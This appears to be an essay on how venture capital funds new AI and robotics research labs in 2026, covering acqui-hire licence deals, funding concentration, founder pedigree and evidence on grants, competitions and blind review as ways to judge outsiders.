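Investors in a failed AI laboratory may still recover their money if a larger company wants its researchers. The larger company hires the founders and much of the staff, and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up can then pass the fee to its shareholders, starting with those who hold preferred shares. In 2024 Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI.

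Suppose a laboratory has raised $500 million, all in preferred shares, and has $150 million left when its founders conclude that their idea won't work. If it closes with no debts, investors recover 30 cents on the dollar. If a large company instead pays $400 million for a licence and hires the team, the laboratory has $550 million. The investors get all $500 million back, and $50 million remains for the founders and staff who own ordinary shares.

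The chance of such a deal can make an investment worthwhile even without stages. In the first example, an investor who paid $100 million at once lost $20 million on average. If 40% of the failures end in a deal that returns his whole investment, he recovers an extra $36 million on average and makes an average profit of $16 million.

A bet on people may be safer than a bet on an idea. Nobody will pay much for a training method that doesn't work, but an engineer who has learned to run thousands of chips at once can be useful on a different project. A generalist investor may also find it easier to learn whether several large companies want to hire a researcher than whether her theory is right.

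The investors' protection is far from secure, however, because the researchers can leave. A large company can recruit them one at a time and pay the start-up nothing. It may still prefer to buy a licence, because that reduces the risk of a lawsuit over trade secrets or because the founders insist that their backers get something. *AI Is Going Back to the Lab* reports that prominent researchers have already left new laboratories for large technology companies, which has worried investors. If a large company hires the founders just after a promising result, investors may get their money back but miss out on an exceptionally large return.

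The more a laboratory raises, the more a buyer must pay for investors to recover their money. If a laboratory with 100 researchers has spent $1 billion, the buyer would have to pay $10 million per researcher, in addition to salaries. Some large companies have offered individual AI experts packages worth $100 million or more, so such a price is possible while they are competing for talent. But if demand for AI falls, many laboratories could fail in the same year that these companies stop hiring.

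## Which AI and robotics research gets the money

American start-ups raised $515.8 billion of venture capital between January and September 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies received 82.7% of it, or about $427 billion, according to the industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026). With sums this large, how venture investors choose founders can affect which AI and robotics ideas anyone gets to try.

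### Where the money went

A few companies account for most of the increase. Worldwide venture investment reached $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised a third of it, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчурный рынок вырос до $698,3 млрд за три квартала 2026 года* (2026). In the first quarter, five American companies raised $188.6 billion, more than half of the world total. Of that, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026).

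Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. Those five companies therefore received about three fifths of the $412.7 billion that the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) counts for the United States in the first half of the year. The rest went to roughly 9,600 other deals. These totals include some money that isn't new, since investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion.

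Investment was slightly less concentrated in the third quarter. Worldwide investment fell by about 25% to $159 billion, of which AI companies received $102 billion, or 64%. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but they took only about a third of the money. These figures come from the database company Crunchbase, as reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Half of the quarter's money went to companies founded since 2022, so investors were not just adding to their stakes in older ones.

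Totals for neolabs vary by source. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40, with $40 billion between them. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites a narrower count of 29 labs founded since June 2024, which have raised $23 billion. The venture firm Leonis Capital studied 119. The term has no official definition, and a company that sells software while doing research could be counted or left out.

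| What the figure covers | Period | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All venture capital, worldwide | January to September 2026 | $698.3 billion | Kommersant |
| All venture capital, United States | January to September 2026 | $515.8 billion | NVCA |
| AI companies, United States | January to September 2026 | About $427 billion | Calculated from NVCA |
| AI companies, worldwide | July to September 2026 | $102 billion | International Business Times |
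| Robotics companies, worldwide | July to September 2026 | $10 billion or more | International Business Times |
| Humanoid robot companies | January to late November 2026 | Nearly $12 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Neolabs | Up to mid-2026 | $40 billion | Radical Ventures |

These rows don't add up to a meaningful total because the categories overlap, and the robotics company Embo, for example, could appear in several. Humanoid funding is more than double the record set in 2025, but it is less than 2% of worldwide venture investment and about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in a single round.

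### Whether smaller companies lost out

The share of American venture money going to rounds below $100 million fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. However, the dollar amounts do not suggest that the giant AI rounds have left other companies short of money.

| United States | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All venture investment | $215.2 billion | $319.2 billion | $412.7 billion |
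| Share in rounds below $100 million | 43.8% | 33.1% | 12.5% |
| Amount in rounds below $100 million | $94 billion | $106 billion | $51 billion |

If smaller rounds continued at their first-half pace, they would total about $103 billion in 2026, close to the 2025 figure. Funding for companies outside AI has also held up, at about $110 billion in 2025 and $57 billion in the first half of 2026. The boom seems mostly to have added money to the largest rounds. Smaller companies might have raised more without it, though, and some may have started calling themselves AI companies to attract investors.

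AI companies made up about 43% of American deals in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, but their share of the money rose from 65.5% to 86% as investors gave them far larger sums. Investors also valued AI companies more highly. The median Series A valuation, before the new money, was $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for other companies.

The venture firms themselves have become more concentrated, which may matter more for unusual research in the long run. Funds of at least $500 million made up only 6% of American venture funds raised through September but raised 78.1% of the money. First-time funds raised about 4.5%. NVCA reports that only 81 of them closed, which puts 2026 on course for the lowest number in a decade. A new firm can't easily win a place in a famous founder's round, so it has a stronger reason to look for founders whom others have missed. Nisha Dua, whose firm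 BBG Ventures competes this way, says in the PitchBook and NVCA report that capital converges on "the same founder archetypes". She has an interest in persuading pension funds and endowments of this, but the fundraising figures support her view that newer firms are struggling.

### How a founder's former employer can steer research

Investors can influence the direction of research without having an opinion about it. Suppose 100 researchers at famous laboratories and 400 elsewhere would like to start companies. At the famous laboratories, 80% favour approach A and 20% favour approach B. Elsewhere, 40% favour A and 60% favour B. If investors picked founders at random and gave them equal sums, 48% of the money would go to A. If they were four times as likely to fund someone from a famous laboratory as someone from elsewhere, A would get 60%.

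Selecting founders by pedigree can also help fund ideas that the laboratories have neglected, because researchers who disagree with their employer have more reason to leave. If the laboratory researchers who favour B are four times as likely as everyone else to start a company, A's share drops to 46%, slightly below what it would get from a random choice.

There is fairly strong evidence that venture money tends to go to people who leave a few laboratories. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders who came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three leading laboratories combined. Some other teams formed in doctoral programmes and raised money without having worked in industry, but the only universities named are Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Radical invests in several neolabs, so it knows the field well and has a reason to present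 it favourably. Its count also leaves out founders who tried to raise money and failed. DeepMind may have supplied so many founders because investors prefer its staff, or because its staff are unusually good at this work and keen to leave.

There is less evidence that investors then fund copies of the same research programme. World models are the most likely case. *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* (Palazzolo and Hornstein) describes newcomers following Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Yann LeCun's AMI. Emulate and Embo also work in this area. Investors may have copied one another in an information cascade, or several research groups may have seen the same promising results and drawn the same conclusion. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when each team began its research and whether it changed direction after a rival raised money.

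Something similar may be happening in robotics. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that the humanoid companies she has met are all building "robot gyms" to collect training data. This suggests they agree, perhaps rightly, that a lack of data is holding them back, though Jinga is not a neutral observer because her company sells data.

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, gives some support to the worry about narrowing. It found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers involving private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and were more influential. The companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. But the study appeared before the current wave of neolabs and did not test whether venture capital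 caused any of this.

### What the neolabs are trying

The neolabs are not all trying to build the same thing. Radical Ventures divides those that aim for general intelligence into six groups.

| Approach | The belief behind it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Models trained on text will reach a limit, and AI must learn to predict what happens next in an environment | World Labs, AMI, Decart |
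| Recursive self-improvement | Models can propose and adopt improvements to their own design | Recursive, Inherent |
| Reinforcement learning | Trial and error in a good simulator can discover things that humans have never written down | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection |
| Continual learning | A model should go on learning after its main training ends | Core Automation, Adaption Labs |
| Diffusion | A model can write faster by drafting a whole block of text and refining it than by adding one word or part of a word at a time | Inception Labs |
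| Energy-based models | A model should score complete solutions against a set of constraints and search for the best | Logical Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes |

Some of these labs clearly depart from what their founders' old employers were doing. LeCun spent years at Meta arguing that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, and AMI is his alternative. Jerry Tworek, who founded Core Automation, said when he left OpenAI that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. Dissenters like these pull the money towards approach B in the example above.

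Some founders are continuing the work that made their former employers famous. David Silver led the reinforcement-learning research behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, before he founded Ineffable Intelligence. Emulate's founders are still working on world models, as they did at DeepMind. A new company may give such researchers more money or freedom, but it adds less variety to the field than one would expect from a separate company.

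Investors sometimes argue that only a start-up is likely to pursue a particular method. In Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, the firm's partners discuss why large laboratories are unlikely to pursue diffusion for language while their existing method is still producing gains. Their account of the incentives is reasonable, but a large laboratory can explore a method without depending on it, as Google did when it presented an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

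The labels are also imprecise. Radical lists Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, while Rojas says the company is trying to train large models with less data and keep chips from sitting idle. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a lab can work on several problems, but an investor who wants one company from each group needs to read the research plans too.

Funding is even more uneven between these labs and the established ones. Radical Ventures estimates that all the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the leading laboratories. The neolabs' share is less than 4% of the combined total. These figures exaggerate the gap in research spending, because the leading laboratories also spend money on serving customers and study some of the same alternatives. An untested method may also need less money.

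Valuations are just as lopsided. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) estimate that private investors value AI research companies at $1.68 trillion in total. General-purpose labs account for 93.6% of that by their estimate, and four companies make up almost all of the general-purpose share. Joshi and colleagues work for or advise the venture firm NEA, which backs several specialised labs. They argue that the next good investments will be in fields such as biology and materials, partly because reinforcement learning works best where someone can measure whether an answer is right, for example by testing whether a molecule binds to its target.

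That could affect which research gets funded, largely regardless of pedigree. A generalist investor can understand a binding test more easily than an argument about the nature of intelligence, and so may prefer research whose results a laboratory can check. This preference would reward honest measurement, but it would also make it harder to raise money for research on questions without a clear test. This is only an argument so far, and it may be wrong, since investors have also given billions to labs whose goals are very hard to measure.

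Suppliers may also influence which research gets funded. Nvidia invests in more AI model companies than any venture firm does, and computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending. Nvidia's investments include Flapping Airplanes, which raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation to get more out of each chip and each piece of data. A chipmaker might be expected to favour methods that need more chips, but Nvidia could still sell more chips if cheaper training leads more companies to train models.

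### Whether other founders get less money or get it later

Founders without the usual credentials are still getting funded, whatever is happening in billion-dollar rounds. PitchBook and NVCA estimate that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set a record of more than 10,000 for the year. J.P. Morgan, a sponsor of their report, says more founders without technical training are starting companies because AI tools have made it easier.

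In the second quarter, companies in the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 21% of American deals but received 69% of the money. Without Anthropic's round, they would have received about 43% of the money, still twice their share of deals. Skilled AI researchers are concentrated there, so the area's large share of funding may partly reflect where the best opportunities are.

A few giant rounds can make comparisons of funding shares almost meaningless. Companies with at least one woman among their founders received 57.1% of American venture money in the first half of 2026, mainly because that group includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies founded only by women received 0.7%, or $2.9 billion, from 5.1% of the deals. If none of their rounds reached $100 million, they received about 5.6% of the money in rounds below that size, close to their share of deals. Their low share of the total would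 then come from their absence from the largest rounds, which pay for frontier AI research.

None of this shows how an unknown researcher would fare against a former DeepMind employee with an equally good plan. The evidence for unequal treatment comes from other settings. Lyonnet and Stern, for example, found that French investors overvalued graduates of elite schools. Fu and Taylor estimated what investors lose by checking too little, but not which kinds of research lose out.

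There is even less evidence that outsiders get money later. Andrei Danescu, who co-founded Dexory with Jinga in 2015, recalls that investors and specialists then doubted that data collected by warehouse robots had any value. The company has since raised $280 million. Its history illustrates how an unfashionable idea can wait for funding, but Dexory is a company that survived. A fair comparison would include robotics founders who heard the same objection and gave up, along with those whose ideas really were bad.

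### The case for backing familiar names

Investors have good reason to rely on credentials, because ignoring where founders had worked would leave them with less information. Critics of this practice need to offer investors a better way to judge founders.

A very large investment in research also needs a founder who can recruit quickly, as Jeff Dean did for Discovery Loop, and keep the people she hires. Radical Ventures warns that established laboratories may offer a failing neolab's staff ten times their pay.

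Investors who follow credentials have also funded risky ideas. OpenAI bet that much larger models would develop new abilities when this was still unproven, and a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Venture investors now cite both companies as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. But these are the two best outcomes, picked in hindsight, and together they raised only $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Neolabs raised about seven times that in a single year. Research may have become more expensive, or investors may be overpaying for it.

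The defence is weakest when the investor could have paid for a cheap test first. A reputation helps a founder hire 100 people, but she may need only five to find out whether her method works on a small model. An investor who requires a famous name even for that first experiment loses the chance to learn cheaply about unknown founders.

### Start-ups first funded in hot markets

In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested whether a rush of money into one field is a sign that investors have stopped thinking. They followed American companies that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004, and compared those funded when investors were backing many new companies with those funded in quieter periods.

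Companies first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt and less likely to go public than those funded in quiet periods. But those that did go public were worth more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors backed riskier and more innovative companies in hot markets. Lower standards alone should not have made the survivors better. The pattern held even among the most experienced venture firms, so it wasn't just due to inexperienced investors entering the market.

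Companies funded in a hot year can fail more often and still be worth more in total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of 100 companies funded in a quiet year go public at an average value of $300 million, for a total of $3.6 billion. If only 9 of 100 companies funded in a hot year go public, but at an average value of $500 million, their total is $4.5 billion.

Good technology can attract money, so the researchers needed a change in venture funding that was unrelated to the quality of new start-ups. They used fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private investments as a whole, so venture firms tend to receive more when buyout funds do. The results suggest that extra money itself causes investors to try more unusual companies.

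The likely mechanism is financing risk, the risk that nobody will fund a company's next stage. When money is plentiful, investors worry less about this, so they can make a small first investment in an experimental company and see how it does.

This is the best evidence in favour of the present boom, but the fit is imperfect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured how many companies investors were funding. By that measure 2026 is hot, since first investments are heading for a record. But 2026 stands out most for the size of its largest rounds, and a $65 billion investment in an established laboratory is not a small experiment. High values on the day of listing can also reflect stock market enthusiasm, particularly in a sample that includes the internet boom of the late 1990s. This is less of a concern for the patent results.

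A hot market also helps only while it lasts. PitchBook and NVCA warn that startup prices at every stage now depend heavily on expectations for AI, so disappointment could cause a broad fall. A neolab that needs three more rounds would then face the risk, hidden during the boom, of not being able to raise them.

### Research grants

Public agencies also fund research. They can have expert reviewers choose the projects, and they don't need a share of the profits. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) studied how US Department of Energy grants under the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme affected young companies.

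Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many won, so Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. A first-phase grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Winners also produced more patents and were more likely to earn revenue. Every 100 grants cost $15 million and led about nine additional companies to raise venture capital, or one for every $1.7 million in grants.

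A grant could have this effect because investors assume that an official expert has approved the technology, or because the money pays for a prototype that they can judge. Howell concludes that the first explanation is probably wrong. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would do well, so investors could learn little about quality from a win. The second-phase grants, worth about $1 million, did not increase venture funding in the same way, although one might expect a larger award to impress investors more.

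The grants had more effect on companies that were short of money, which fits the prototype explanation. Certification could also explain this, though less clearly, because young companies lack both money and a public record and so would also benefit most from a certificate. The rankings' failure to predict success is more convincing evidence for the prototype explanation. It also means that the programme helped even though officials had limited ability to identify which companies would succeed.

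That result is encouraging for founders without impressive CVs, because investors have less need to guess who will succeed if a small amount of money can make an idea testable. Congress has recently renewed the programme until 2031. But while an energy company may be able to build a useful prototype for $150,000, an AI researcher with the same sum can train only small models, which isn't enough to test a claim that holds only at the largest scale. Flapping Airplanes' latest round would pay for more than 6,600 grants of that size.

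### Open competitions

New venture competitions, in which start-ups present their plans to judges for prizes, also seem to help. In *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital*, Howell (2020) studied 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions. Winning a round raised a venture's chance of getting outside finance by roughly a third. The judges' rankings also predicted later success, even after accounting for the effect of winning.

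Certification is a much better explanation here than it was for the energy grants, because the judges' opinions were informative and winners could show investors that they had won. An award must meet both conditions to work as a certificate. If a competition's judges knew nothing about machine learning, winning would give an AI founder publicity but give investors no reason to believe her claims.

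Competitions can also reproduce the advantages of being well connected. Howell and Nanda (2019), in *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship*, studied a Harvard competition that assigned participants to judging panels at random. Meeting more venture capitalists on the panel made men more likely to found a venture-backed company later, but the effect was much smaller for women. Men were more likely than women to contact the judges afterwards. Organisers who want to help outsiders may therefore need to arrange follow-up meetings too.

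In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition that tested robotics teams' machines instead of their presentations. It invited teams to race driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford won the $2 million prize. A spectator with no knowledge of robotics could see which vehicles had finished, and no team could rehearse the exact route because the organisers revealed it only two hours before the start.

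Stanford, which won, and Carnegie Mellon, whose vehicles came second and third, were both established institutions. But everyone could see that their teams had earned their reputations on the same course as their rivals. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started the Google project that became Waymo. A similar contest for household robots would have to use unfamiliar homes and count every human intervention. It would also need to leave room for machines that are good at other tasks, because a prize for one goal can draw everyone towards it.

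### Blind review

Reviewers can't be impressed by a famous employer if they don't know who wrote the proposal. *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested the effect of names at a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom saw the authors' names. Those two favoured papers from well-known authors, top universities and leading technology companies. For papers from leading companies, seeing the names made the odds of a recommendation to accept about 2.1 times as high, which would raise a 25% chance to 41%.

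The reviewers who saw the names may have used them sensibly, since a good research group probably makes fewer hidden mistakes. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) removed differences in quality by sending all reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the little-known researcher's name. Even if names carry some information, a gap of 42 percentage points for identical work is hard to justify.

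Blind review does not remove every disadvantage. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) examined research proposals to the Gates Foundation. Women received lower scores even though reviewers did not know who had applied. The gap largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the words applicants used to describe their projects. Reviewers may reward a writing style that is more common among some groups than others.

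A venture investor can't choose entirely blind, because he is also investing in the team. In frontier AI, an expert may also recognise the founders from their method. But the investor could hide the names for part of the process. Outside specialists could give final scores to an anonymous research plan and the results of a small experiment before the investor meets the founders. The volunteer mentors at MIT worked in much this way, and their interest predicted success in research-intensive sectors.

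Founders with a valuable secret may refuse to send it to a panel that includes their competitors' colleagues. Others would probably accept the risk to get a serious review. If three specialists each spent two hours on each of 1,000 plans and charged $200 an hour, the reviews would cost $1.2 million, or 0.4% of a single $300 million investment.
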